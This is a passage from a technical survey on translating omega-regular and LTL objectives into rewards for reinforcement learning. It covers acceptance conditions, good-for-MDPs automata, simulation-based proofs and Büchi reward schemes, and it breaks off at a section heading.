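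Their bound covers the worst case, and much larger values of $\varepsilon$ can be good enough. Hahn and colleagues trained Q-learning on 14 two-player games with $\varepsilon$ between 0.003 and 0.1, and confirmed with a model checker that the resulting policies were optimal or close to it. Smaller values took longer. The game that needed 0.003 took 1,031 seconds, while none of the others took more than 14.

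For ordinary MDPs they also built a variant that uses only $\varepsilon$ and no higher powers of it. It attaches a small random device to the product. The device waits for a while, then tracks the highest priorities that occur. On a problem with six priorities, the variant reduced learning time from 58 to 14 seconds.

### Closure under union

The general theorem replaces the two letters with sets of transitions. A set of transitions is a recurring set if some run of the automaton takes exactly these transitions infinitely often. Acceptance depends only on which transitions a run takes infinitely often, so every recurring set is either accepting or rejecting. The accepting sets are *closed under union* if every recurring set formed by combining accepting sets is also accepting. In the one-state automaton, the a-loop alone and the b-loop alone are accepting, but the set containing both is rejecting,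 so its accepting sets are not closed under union.

According to the theorem, a deterministic automaton has a memoryless reward translation only if its accepting sets and its rejecting sets are both closed under union. Hahn and colleagues assume that the reward total is positional, meaning some positional policy always maximizes it, and convex, meaning any random mixture of positional maximizers also maximizes it.

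The proof repeats the coin-tossing argument in an environment where the robot can produce any letter at any time. Suppose two accepting sets have a rejecting union. For each set, there is a policy whose runs end up in it, and both policies must earn the maximum. By convexity, a mixture of the two must also earn the maximum, but it fails because it keeps returning to both sets. Now suppose two rejecting sets have an accepting union. The two corresponding policies must earn the minimum, and so must their mixture, even though it succeeds.

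In the published version, Hahn and colleagues count average reward as convex, but the parity automaton in the level rooms is a counterexample. With 1 for a repetition and 0 for a change, "go to A and stay there" and "go to B and stay there" both average 1, but an even mixture of them averages one half. The conclusion still holds, because the environment with two buildings works for any two accepting sets with a rejecting union if each letter is replaced with a loop through the automaton that covers one of the sets. Alternating between the loops again earns a weighted average of what they earn separately, so it is at least as good as one of them. For two rejecting sets with an accepting union, alternating is the only way to succeed, but it can't earn more than the better of the two failing loops.

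The theorem's scope also depends on whether the sets contain states or transitions. Hahn and colleagues define them over states but let rewards depend on transitions. Taken literally, their theorem would then exclude the two-state automaton that remembers the last letter, since each state alone is accepting and the two together are rejecting. Yet the random-stopping scheme works on this automaton. Defining the sets over transitions removes the conflict. The two self-loops can't both recur unless the transitions between the states do too, so the union of the self-loops is not a recurring set and the closure requirement doesn't apply to it.

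### Why the complement matters

The theorem can equivalently be stated in terms of memory. In one example, a corridor has one door to room A and one to room B, and each room leads only back to the corridor. The task is to visit at least one of the rooms only finitely often, FG ¬a ∨ FG ¬b. If every label is either a or b, this is the settling property. A positional policy can do this by always using the same door.

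The complement of the task is GF a ∧ GF b, which requires visiting both rooms infinitely often. A policy that doesn't randomize has to remember which door it used last to do this, so every positional policy fails. Suppose some reward ranked all policies correctly for the original task. Its negative would rank them correctly for the complement. Like any discounted or average reward, the negative would be maximized by some positional policy. That policy would use the same door forever and fail the complement, even though another policy satisfies it with certainty, so no such reward exists.

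In general, a memoryless translation requires positional optimal policies for both the property and its complement. Rabin conditions guarantee them only for the property, and Streett conditions only for the complement. Hahn and colleagues also prove that if a policy needs memory to make an accepting set recur, the rejecting sets are not closed under union. Such a policy has to vary its choice in some state. Fixing any one of these choices leaves a smaller, rejecting set, and the union of these rejecting sets is the accepting set.

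The table gives their classification. "Upward closed" means that a set's status carries over to every larger recurring set that contains it. A co-Büchi condition accepts if no transition from a given bad set recurs. A generalized co-Büchi condition has several bad sets and accepts if, for at least one of them, no transition in the set recurs. A weak automaton is a Büchi automaton in which every strongly connected part is either entirely accepting or entirely non-accepting.

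| Condition | Accepting sets | Rejecting sets | Positional policies suffice for the property | Positional policies suffice for the complement | Memoryless reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | upward closed | upward closed | yes | yes | yes |
| Büchi | upward closed | closed under union | yes | yes | yes |
| Co-Büchi | closed under union | upward closed | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | closed under union | closed under union | yes | yes | yes |
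| Generalized Büchi | upward closed | no requirement | no | yes | no |
| Generalized co-Büchi | no requirement | upward closed | yes | no | no |
| Streett | closed under union | no requirement | no | yes | no |
| Rabin | no requirement | closed under union | yes | no | no |

A "no" in the last column means that some automata with that condition have no memoryless reward, though others may have one. For example, a Rabin automaton with a single pair is equivalent to a parity automaton in which bad transitions have priority 2, good ones priority 1 and all others priority 0. This is why the one-pair automaton for the four-cell grid caused no trouble, and why *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, which begins with one-pair automata, doesn't contradict the theorem.

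Casares, Colcombet and colleagues (2023), in *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata*, proved a closely related result that doesn't involve rewards. A deterministic automaton can use parity marks in place of its own, with the same states and transitions, if and only if its accepting and its rejecting sets are both closed under union. Together with the theorem and the random-stopping scheme, this implies that a deterministic automaton has a faithful memoryless reward if and only if it can use parity marks in this way. Casares and Mascle (2024), in *The Complexity of Simplifying ω-Automata through the Alternating Cycle Decomposition*, showed that this can be checked in polynomial time if the acceptance condition is given in a suitable format.

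### Where the theorem stops

The theorem rules out a reward function that works in every environment. A simple reward on a Rabin automaton may still work in a particular environment, just as rewarding only *a* worked in the level rooms.

There are three ways to avoid this impossibility result. The automaton can be nondeterministic, so that the learner makes some of the automaton's choices. The reward function can have its own memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that finite memory is enough to translate every omega-regular property into average reward without changing which policies are optimal. Finally, the reward total can be non-convex in a way that penalizes mixtures, although standard algorithms don't maximize totals of this kind.

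### The price of a different automaton

The most direct fix is to convert the Rabin automaton into a parity automaton. *From Streett automata to Rabin automata and Back*, lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute, explains the classical method for Streett automata, which can be adapted to Rabin automata by complementing before and after. The new automaton keeps a list of the pairs and moves a pair to the end whenever one of its bad transitions occurs. Pairs whose bad transitions eventually stop therefore collect at the front and stay there in a fixed order. A good transition of a pair yields an odd priority and a bad one an even priority. Both priorities are higher the closer the pair is to the front, and at the same position a bad transition has a higher priority than a good one.

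For the one-state automaton for the settling property, the list contains two pairs. Reading a is bad for the pair for b, so that pair moves to the end. Reading b moves the other pair to the end. The order of the list therefore records the last letter read, which gives the two-state parity automaton from before.

With $r$ pairs there are $r!$ possible orders, and in the worst case this factorial growth is unavoidable. Casares and Mascle consider $r$ Rabin pairs, each with its own good mark and bad mark. A Rabin automaton needs only one state, but the smallest deterministic parity automaton has at least $r!$ states, which is 120 for five pairs and 3,628,800 for ten. A tabular learner would have to learn values for every combination of automaton state and environment state.

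Many automata are far from this worst case. The tools Spot and Owl implement a conversion by Casares and colleagues that uses the automaton's structure to duplicate as few states as possible. The result isn't always the smallest parity automaton, because a smaller one may exist that doesn't arise by duplicating states. In one of their examples, the conversion gives four states where three are enough.

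For Rabin automata, nondeterminism requires far fewer states. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversion to a Büchi automaton that makes a single guess. The automaton starts in a copy of the original with no accepting transitions. At some point the learner picks a Rabin pair and jumps to a copy reserved for it, where good transitions are accepting and bad ones lead to a dead end. With $n$ states and $k$ pairs, this takes $n(k+1)+1$ states. The result is good-for-MDPs, which means the learner can make the guess as it goes along without lowering the best achievable satisfaction probability in any finite MDP.

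The automaton with the jump has fewer states, but the learner must also learn when to jump, which can make learning much slower. In the 2020 experiments, Hahn and colleagues compared a Büchi automaton with a jump of this kind to parity automata on the same five tasks. On a task called chocolates, learning took 1,524 seconds with the Büchi automaton, 13 with the original random-stopping scheme and 8 with the variant for MDPs. The learner had many opportunities to jump too early and rarely waited long enough when exploring at random. On another task, shoot1, the Büchi automaton was fastest, at 0.36 seconds, compared with more than 2,000 for the original scheme and 33 for the variant. The parity schemes needed a very small $\varepsilon$ on that task to estimate the satisfaction probability accurately.

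Streett automata are harder to replace, because one guess can't settle every pair. They arise in practice, since each requirement like the earlier one about requests and grants adds a pair. Converting a Streett automaton with $n$ states and $k$ pairs into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can take $n \cdot 2^{\Theta(k)}$ states, which is exponential in the number of pairs.

Hahn and colleagues avoid this growth with alternating automata, in which an opponent makes some of the choices. The learner starts in a copy of the Streett automaton and at some point declares that it has reached an end component it will cover completely. From then on, whenever a bad state of some pair occurs, the opponent may challenge the learner to reach a good state of the same pair. The learner wins if it meets every challenge, or if the opponent always issues another one. It loses if it never declares, or if it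 fails to meet the opponent's last challenge. For the property GF a ∧ GF b, the opponent can respond to an a by demanding a b, and to a b by demanding an a, so a robot that settles in one room loses.

For a Streett automaton with $n$ states and $k$ pairs, the alternating automaton has $n(k+2)$ states. The lecture notes present a family of Streett automata due to Christof Löding whose member with ten pairs has 20 states. Its alternating version has 240 states, while every equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton has at least 3,628,800. The same lower bound applies to deterministic parity automata, since they are a special case of Rabin automata. The Büchi condition in the resulting game works with the same kind of random-stopping reward, and a two-player Q-learning algorithm can train on it.

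The trained policy is not yet a controller for the real environment, because it responds to challenges and the real environment contains none. To decide which of the trained responses to follow, the controller has to record the order in which the pairs' good states last occurred. This record can again take up to $k!$ values, but the controller needs it only when it acts, and the learner never has to explore its values. The paper proves that the construction is correct but reports no training runs. The guarantee also requires that chance alone governs the environment. If a real adversary chooses some of the moves, it can wait for the learner's declaration and then make the one bad move that the learner can no longer answer, even though the resulting word has the property.

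## A Büchi automaton that must guess the next letter

Training with the random-stopping reward for parity automata can take a very long time. A Büchi condition is easier to turn into rewards, because the designer only has to reward the learner for accepting transitions. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express the settling property, FG a ∨ FG b, but nondeterministic ones can express every omega-regular property.

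A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same letter, so a single word can have many runs. The automaton accepts the word if at least one run is accepting. Picking an accepting run may require knowing the whole word, but a learner must choose each transition after seeing only the beginning. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) worked out when a learner can do this without lowering its best achievable probability of producing an accepted word.

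### Choices as extra actions

In the product with a deterministic automaton, the learner picks an action and the letter determines the automaton's next state. If the automaton is nondeterministic, Hahn and colleagues have the learner pick the next state too. Each action in the product then pairs an environment action with a successor state for the automaton. In the two rooms, *switch* might become "switch, and move the automaton to state 2". In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) number the successors from 1 to k instead of naming them. This needs fewer actions because every state uses the same numbers.

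The second half of the pair affects the reward but not the environment, so a robot can behave perfectly and still receive no reward if the learner chooses the wrong run of the automaton.

### Predicting a fair coin

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the danger with an automaton that accepts every infinite word over a and b. One version has a start state and two others, *expect a* and *expect b*. After the first letter, the learner moves to one of these two. *Expect a* has transitions only for the letter a, and the learner chooses whether to follow one to *expect a* or *expect b*. If a b arrives instead, the run fails for good. *Expect b* works the same way with the letters swapped, and every transition out of the two states is accepting. For each word, there is a run whose choices match every upcoming letter, so the automaton accepts the word.

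If a fair coin produces the letters, the property holds with probability 1, since every word satisfies it. In the product, however, the learner must guess each toss in advance. It guesses the first n tosses correctly with probability $2^{-n}$, and no policy can do better, so the probability of an accepting run is 0.

A wrong value can lead a learner to choose badly, though it does no harm in an environment with nothing to decide. If we add a letter c on which every run fails, the property becomes G ¬c. Suppose the robot must choose between two doors. Behind the first, a fair coin produces a's and b's forever. Behind the second, the robot sees a's forever with probability 0.1 and c's forever otherwise. The first door satisfies the property with probability 1 but has value 0 in the product, while the second has value 0.1. A learner that maximizes the probability of an accepting run therefore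 takes the second door and violates the property with probability 0.9.

An automaton that must guess the next letter can still succeed with random guesses. *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini, 2025) describes one that also accepts every word over a and b. In this automaton, a wrong prediction leads back to the start, and a single correct one is enough to accept everything that follows. If a fair coin chooses the letters, a random guess is eventually correct with probability 1. The paper also gives a co-Büchi version, in which wrong predictions still lead back to the start but count as bad transitions. A run then succeeds only if the wrong predictions eventually stop, and they never do when a fair coin chooses the letters.

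### Two probabilities that should agree

Hahn and colleagues compare two numbers for an environment $\mathcal{M}$ and an automaton $\mathcal{A}$. The semantic satisfaction probability is the optimal satisfaction probability from before, and it depends only on which words the automaton accepts:

$$\mathrm{PSem} = \sup_{\text{policies on } \mathcal{M}} \Pr(\text{the word is accepted by } \mathcal{A}).$$

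The syntactic satisfaction probability is the best that a learner can achieve when it also has to produce the accepting run:

$$\mathrm{PSyn} = \sup_{\text{policies on } \mathcal{M}\times\mathcal{A}} \Pr(\text{the chosen run is accepting}).$$

PSyn cannot exceed PSem, because only accepted words have accepting runs. For deterministic automata, the two are equal. An automaton is good-for-MDPs if PSyn and PSem are equal in every finite MDP. The guessing automaton is not good-for-MDPs, because the coin gives PSem = 1 and PSyn = 0.

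The definition compares only the best values, but it also guarantees good policies. Whenever the chosen run accepts, the word that the policy produces has the property. A policy that achieves PSyn on the product therefore satisfies the property with probability at least PSyn. If PSyn equals PSem, that policy is optimal for the property itself.

To check whether an automaton is good-for-MDPs, one needs to consider only Markov chains, which are environments with no actions to choose between. Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova prove this in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (2022) by fixing an optimal policy that uses a deterministic parity automaton as its memory. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone drives the environment, and the only choices left are between the transitions of the automaton being tested. An automaton that fails in some MDP therefore also fails in some Markov chain, an environment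 like the coin.

An older, stricter condition is called good-for-games, or history-deterministic. An automaton meets it if its choices can succeed even against an opponent who picks each letter after seeing all earlier choices. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) proves that every such automaton is good-for-MDPs. But Weinhuber and colleagues point out that good-for-games Büchi automata express only what deterministic Büchi automata express, so they can't express the settling property. Good-for-MDPs Büchi automata can express every omega-regular property, so Kazemi and colleagues can restrict their method to them without excluding any task.

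However, the guarantee depends on fixed probabilities. In an interval MDP, each transition probability is known only to lie in some range, and the agent must prepare for the worst values. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that good-for-MDPs automata give the right answer for a subclass called stable interval MDPs, but that interval MDPs in general require good-for-games automata.

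### Limit-deterministic automata and the single jump

The most common good-for-MDPs automata are limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs). Like the Büchi automaton that guesses a Rabin pair, an LDBA starts in an initial part without accepting transitions and can jump to a deterministic accepting part, which it cannot leave. An LDBA can express the settling property with three states and a dead end.

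| State | Letter a | Letter b |
|---|---|---|
| *wait* | *wait* or *only a* | *wait* or *only b* |
| *only a* | *only a*, accepting | dead end |
| *only b* | dead end | *only b*, accepting |

A robot that stays in room A can jump to *only a* at once and collect accepting transitions forever. A robot that starts in B and intends to settle in A must wait until it has left B before jumping. If it jumps to *only b* while still in B, the next a makes the run fail, even though the robot then does what the task requires.

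In a finite MDP, the learner can wait for the right moment to jump without reducing its chance of acceptance. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* proves this for the property "finitely many a's", and the same argument covers settling. Fixing an optimal policy with finite memory turns the environment into a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, the chain eventually stays in an end component and keeps visiting all its states. If all these states have the label a, the learner jumps to *only a*, and if all have the label b, it jumps to *only b*. If both labels occur, the word doesn't settle, and no choice of jump could make the run accepting. So the probability that the run is accepting equals the probability that the word settles.

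The jump works because the learner can postpone it, but the definition of an LDBA doesn't guarantee that it can. Suppose the automaton has two waiting states instead of one, each allowing a jump to only one of the accepting states, and the learner must pick between them on the first letter. This automaton accepts the same words and is still limit-deterministic. But if a coin toss after the first letter determines whether the robot sees a's or b's forever, the learner has to pick before the toss, so PSyn is one half even though PSem is 1. Training on one Rabin pair at a time failed on the four-cell grid for the same reason.

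Schewe and colleagues give a similar example for a property that contains just two words, aaaa… and abbbb…. Their automaton must choose between them when it reads the first a. Their Markov chain produces only these two words, so PSem is 1, but the better choice succeeds with probability only 2/3.

Hahn and colleagues therefore call an LDBA suitable if it is good-for-MDPs. The usual translations produce suitable LDBAs. The standard construction starts from an arbitrary Büchi automaton, and its initial part records every state that automaton could currently be in, so the learner loses no options by waiting. At any step, the learner may jump to the accepting part by selecting some of the recorded states, and the accepting part then follows the selection deterministically.

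### Slim automata

If the original automaton could be in any of ten states, there are 1,023 nonempty subsets to jump to. An algorithm that knows the environment can easily find the right one by working backwards from success, but a learner has to try them. Hahn and colleagues designed slim automata to limit each step to at most two successors.

A slim automaton keeps two sets of states of the original automaton. The first contains the states it is currently tracking. The second contains the tracked states that the original could have reached through an accepting transition since this set was last emptied. When the two sets become equal, the slim automaton takes an accepting transition and empties the second set. These steps are deterministic. The learner's only choice is whether to discard the tracked states outside the second set, which also counts as an accepting transition and is possible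 only when the second set is not empty.

The three-state automaton for settling shows how this works. At first, the slim automaton tracks just *wait*. After one a, it tracks *wait* and *only a*, but the second set is still empty because the jump from *wait* to *only a* is not an accepting transition. If the next letter is b, *only b* replaces *only a*, and the learner still has nothing to decide. If the next letter is another a, *only a* enters the second set because its loop is accepting, and the learner may now narrow the tracking to *only a*. After that, every a produces an accepting transition, and a b makes acceptance impossible.

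The slim automaton for this property has seven states, not counting the dead end, and offers a choice only after the same letter has appeared twice in a row. The standard LDBA built from the same three states offers four successors on the first letter, because it can stay in the initial part or jump with any of three selections. Most slim automata are not limit-deterministic, but this one is, because it offers no further choices once it has narrowed the tracking.

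Slim automata can need many states, up to about $3^n$ for an original automaton with $n$ states. Weinhuber and colleagues compared their own implementation of the construction with LDBAs from Owl, a more heavily optimized tool. For one nested formula, Owl produced an automaton with 13 states, while the slim construction produced one with 127.

### Proving an automaton good by simulation

Since slim automata are not generally limit-deterministic, the argument about waiting and jumping once doesn't cover them. Hahn and colleagues instead use a game between two players, the spoiler and the duplicator. At every step, the spoiler chooses a letter and a transition for it in an automaton $\mathcal{B}$, and the duplicator answers with a transition for the same letter in an automaton $\mathcal{A}$. The duplicator wins if the duplicator's run is accepting or the spoiler's is not. If the duplicator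 can always win, $\mathcal{A}$ simulates $\mathcal{B}$.

Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ simulates $\mathcal{B}$, the two are equivalent, and $\mathcal{B}$ is good-for-MDPs. A learner using $\mathcal{A}$ can track $\mathcal{B}$ in memory, make the best choices for $\mathcal{B}$, and use the duplicator's strategy to translate each one into a choice for $\mathcal{A}$. The strategy depends only on the past, so the learner can follow it step by step. Whenever the run of $\mathcal{B}$ accepts, so does the run of $\mathcal{A}$. PSyn for $\mathcal{A}$ is therefore at least PSyn for $\mathcal{B}$, which equals PSem, so $\mathcal{A}$ is good-for-MDPs too.

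For slim automata, the duplicator always tracks at least the states the spoiler tracks in the standard LDBA. He narrows his set only when the smaller set still contains all of hers. Hahn and colleagues show that he then takes at least one accepting transition for every two the spoiler takes, so he takes infinitely many if she does.

The same lemma lets designers shrink good-for-MDPs automata with any reduction technique that preserves simulation. They can also use it to show that an automaton is good-for-MDPs even if it comes from a general-purpose translator that isn't designed to ensure this. Hahn and colleagues tested this second use on 1,000 random LTL formulas over four basic facts. They translated each formula into a Büchi automaton with the tool Spot, built an LDBA from it, and checked whether the original automaton simulates the LDBA.

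| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, and therefore good | 315 |
| Shown good by ordinary simulation | 103 |
| Shown good by a more permissive game | 12 |
| Not simulated | 501 |
| No decision within ten minutes | 69 |

Simulation showed that 115 of the 685 nondeterministic automata were good. These had about 15 states on average, compared with 46 for the LDBAs that Owl produced from the same formulas. A few large differences account for much of that gap, since Spot's automaton was smaller in only about a quarter of the cases.

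The 501 automata that failed may still be good. Hahn and colleagues give a good automaton that fails the ordinary game, for the property GF a ∨ GF b over the letters a, b and c. Its runs must at some point commit to watching for a's or for b's. The spoiler plays a's until the duplicator commits, then plays only the letter the duplicator isn't watching for. The duplicator also loses if he never commits. In a finite MDP, the random transitions don't respond to the commitment in this way. The learner can wait until the run reaches its final end component, see whether a or b recurs there, and commit to one that does.

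The more permissive game reflects this advantage. The spoiler must announce when she has reached her final end component and name an accepting transition that will recur. In the example, she can still name an unhelpful transition that reads c, but the duplicator wins if he may replace it with a later accepting transition. The experiment used only this game and a version without replacements. Stronger versions require the spoiler to reveal long sequences of transitions and quickly become impractical. The results show only that between 43% and 100% of the 1,000 automata are good.

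### Deciding the property exactly

Schewe and colleagues later found a procedure that decides whether any candidate automaton is good-for-MDPs. It builds a slim automaton for the same property and searches for a Markov chain on which the slim automaton succeeds with probability 1 but the candidate doesn't. If the candidate is not good-for-MDPs, the procedure returns such a chain as a counterexample. They prove that an automaton is good-for-MDPs if PSyn = 1 whenever PSem = 1, so the search only has to consider success with probability 1. This simplifies the search because success with probability 1 depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

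For a candidate with $n$ states, the running time is polynomial in $n!$ (about 1.3 trillion for 15 states) or in the size of the alphabet, whichever is larger. This puts the problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It is also PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so a fast general test is unlikely.

The hardness proof uses an automaton that must choose between two branches on its first letter. One branch allows any second letter but afterwards accepts only certain patterns, while the other requires a particular second letter but then accepts every pattern. The automaton is good for MDPs exactly when the first branch's patterns include all finite words, and checking that is PSPACE-complete. If some word is missing, two coin tosses are enough to show that the automaton is not good for MDPs, with PSem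 = 3/4 and PSyn = 1/2. Minimizing a good-for-MDPs automaton is also PSPACE-hard, even if the question is only whether two states are enough.

### How many states the guesses save

The ability to recover from a wrong guess also explains the size differences between these classes. *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe and Tang, 2023) considers words over 0, 1 and $ in which, infinitely often, a $ arrives with a 1 exactly $n$ places before it and no other $ in between. A deterministic automaton has to remember the last $n$ digits, whereas a nondeterministic one can guess, on reading a 1, that the $ will come $n$ places later, and then count. If the guess is wrong, it returns to waiting and can guess again. When the pattern recurs forever in a finite MDP, a learner that keeps trying succeeds infinitely often with probability 1, so this automaton is good-for-MDPs.

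The guessing automaton has $n+2$ states. The smallest equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton has at least $2^{n-1}$, according to a later bound by Schewe and colleagues, and good-for-games Büchi automata still need on the order of $2^{n/2}$. For $n=20$, the guessing automaton has 22 states and a deterministic one has at least 524,288.

If only the first $ counts, a nondeterministic automaton with $n+2$ states still works, but it can no longer recover from a wrong guess. Every good-for-MDPs automaton for this version needs at least $2^n$ states. The size gap between good-for-MDPs automata and unrestricted nondeterministic ones is therefore exponential too.

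Weinhuber and colleagues used repeated guessing to translate formulas of the form GF φ, where a finite stretch of the word is enough to establish φ, into automata. At any moment, the automaton can discard what it has read and start checking for φ again. For "infinitely often, an a followed by a b ten steps later", the automaton has 11 states, while the best alternatives in their comparison had 514 and 1,024, even after a reduction step. In the worst case, the automaton's size is exponential in the length of the formula, while earlier translations can produce automata of doubly exponential size.

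### Leaving the choices to chance

In some automata, a learner doesn't need to learn the choices, because random ones are good enough. Henzinger and colleagues call an automaton stochastically resolvable if some rule produces an accepting run with probability 1 on every accepted word. The rule may use memory and randomness, but it can depend only on the letters so far. The automaton that needs a single correct prediction has this property because the word is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the random choices. An opponent who saw each prediction before choosing the next letter could make every prediction wrong.

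Stochastically resolvable Büchi automata can be exponentially smaller than good-for-games ones. However, they can express only the properties that deterministic Büchi automata express, so they cannot express settling either. The LDBA with the *wait* state shows why. On the word aaaa…, the random rule must eventually jump to *only a* with probability 1, so for some $k$ it has already jumped with positive probability after $k$ letters. Now take the word with $k$ a's, then one b, then a's forever. This word settles, but the run reaches the dead end with positive probability. A learner avoids this problem because it sees the environment's state as well as the letters, so it can tell when no further b is possible.

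Henzinger and colleagues state that stochastically resolvable automata are good-for-MDPs, and Weinhuber and colleagues prove it for random choices that need no memory. The product can therefore make such choices at random, and the learner needs no extra actions for them. Weinhuber and colleagues use this to shrink good-for-MDPs automata. They first make the automaton deterministic by treating the learner's existing choices as part of the input. They then apply a minimization method that introduces new choices, which are made at random. For a formula about acknowledging messages within eight steps, this reduced Owl's automaton from 261 states to 21.

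Henzinger and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can recognize stochastically resolvable Büchi automata in general, and they prove that none can check whether a given random rule works. *Resolving Nondeterminism by Chance* (Paul, Purser and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement so that memoryless random choices need to accept each good word only with probability at least λ. In any MDP, this would guarantee a PSyn of at least λ times PSem, since the learner could follow an optimal policy for the environment and make the automaton's choices at random. Whether an automaton meets a given λ between 0 and 1 is undecidable in general, but decidable if the number of accepting runs per word has a fixed limit.

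## Rewards for Büchi acceptance, and two equivalent automata that lead to opposite policies

With a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton, the learner's only goal is to maximize the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. The obvious reward scheme gives 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for every other transition, with an ordinary discount factor. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) trace this scheme to 2019 work by Hasanbeig and colleagues and call it technically flawed. Hahn and colleagues agree that it is incorrect but write that it usually works well in practice.

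### A constant reward for every accepting transition

The flaw appears in riskReward, an environment that has a safe and a risky policy and comes from Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper. Its property is G ¬b ∧ GF g, or "never enter the blue cell and keep visiting green cells". The safe action leads into a loop with an accepting transition at every second step. With probability $p$, the risky action allows an accepting transition at every step. Otherwise, it leads to the blue cell and the run fails.

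The safe action earns an average reward of 1/2 and the risky one earns $p$, so a learner that maximizes average reward takes the risky action whenever $p > 1/2$. At $p = 0.51$, it accepts a 49% chance of failure because the risky action, if it succeeds, yields rewards twice as often as the safe one.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, work out the same choice with discounting. Counted from the first accepting transition, the safe loop is worth $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and the risky choice $p/(1-\gamma)$. They put the threshold at 1/2 for every discount factor, but their formula makes the risky choice better only when

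$$p > \frac{1}{1+\gamma},$$

which approaches 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the threshold is two thirds, so heavy discounting makes the learner more cautious here.

Heavy discounting doesn't solve the problem in general, because the safe loop may be longer. If the loop has one accepting transition every $k$ steps, the threshold becomes $1/(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1})$, which falls toward $1-\gamma$ as $k$ grows. So for every positive discount factor, there is an environment where the learner takes an avoidable risk. With $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.105, and the learner would accept a failure probability of up to 89%.

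*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a more realistic version. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire hangs across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can go from A to B the long way, through D and C, or it can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the four paths are equally long, a safe round crosses six paths and a round after a successful repair crosses four. The safe policy then earns 1/6 of a reward per path on average, and the risky one earns 4/5 · 1/4 = 1/5. The paper's method first maximizes the probability of satisfying the Büchi condition, which here means completing rounds forever, and uses the discounted reward only to rank policies that are equally good by that measure.

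Both examples depend on a mistake that the robot can't undo. In a communicating MDP, the robot can get from any state to any other, so no single action ruins the run. Kazemi and colleagues restrict their average-reward method to such environments and to absolute liveness properties, which remain true when any finite prefix is added to the word. They prove that the method converges under these conditions, and in their experiments it worked better than competing methods based on discounting.

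### A sink that ends the run

In a 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues introduced a different reward for environments with irreversible mistakes. They add a state, the sink, to the product MDP and choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues as before with probability $\zeta$. Reaching the sink ends the run with a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. This resembles the random-stopping scheme for parity automata, except that a run can only stop with a win.

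A run with $N$ accepting transitions misses the sink with probability $\zeta^N$. The value of a policy, meaning its expected reward, is therefore

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta^{N}\right],$$

where $\zeta^N$ counts as 0 if $N$ is infinite. A successful run reaches the sink with probability 1, no matter how far apart its accepting transitions are. On riskReward, the safe action has value 1 and the risky one has value $p$, because the runs that end in the blue cell contain no accepting transitions. The learner now prefers the safe action for every $p$ below 1 and every $\zeta$.

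The scheme can still overestimate a policy, because a failing run may take some accepting transitions before it fails. To bound the error, take a positional policy with satisfaction probability $a$, and let $f$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in its final end component. Under a positional policy, every transition that remains possible in that component recurs with probability 1. If one of them is accepting, the run succeeds. A failing run must therefore take all its accepting transitions before it settles. If there are $k$ of them, the run reaches the sink with probability

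$$1-\zeta^k = (1-\zeta)\left(1+\zeta+\dots+\zeta^{k-1}\right) \le (1-\zeta)\,k,$$

since each of the $k$ terms in the second bracket is at most 1. Averaging over all runs gives

$$a \;\le\; \text{value} \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

The value is never too low, and it exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most $(1-\zeta)f$.

As with the parity scheme, faithfulness follows because there are finitely many positional policies. Let $\delta$ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest $f$ of any positional policy. If $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} < \delta$, no overestimate is large enough to rank an inferior policy above an optimal one. The learner is not given either number, and a later section covers what it can guarantee without them.

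If some policy succeeds with probability 1, then every reward-maximizing policy is correct for every $\zeta$. This is because the best policy has value 1, and a policy has value 1 only if none of its runs can fail.

### Early acceptance in the "deferred" experiment

A reward can be correct for every $\zeta$ and still mislead a learner with imperfect estimates. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a 41-state model called deferred, where the agent chooses once between two chains of states. All the transitions in the first chain are accepting, but it ends in a component with no accepting transitions, so choosing it gives a satisfaction probability of 0. The second chain has no accepting transitions but ends in a component that does, and choosing it gives a satisfaction probability of 1.

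For each value of $\zeta$, they trained Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five experiments. At low values of $\zeta$, Q-learning rated the two chains equally, so Mungojerrie chose between them at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As $\zeta$ approached 1, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the wrong chain kept falling after the jump and reached its true satisfaction probability of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

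The theorem still holds, because the wrong chain's exact value is always below 1, but the difference can be too small to detect. A chain with 20 accepting transitions, for example, has value $1-\zeta^{20}$, which is 0.88 at $\zeta = 0.9$ but less than one millionth below 1 at $\zeta = 0.5$. So the policy that maximized the reward was correct throughout, but the learner couldn't identify it at low values of $\zeta$.

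### Opposite policies from equivalent automata

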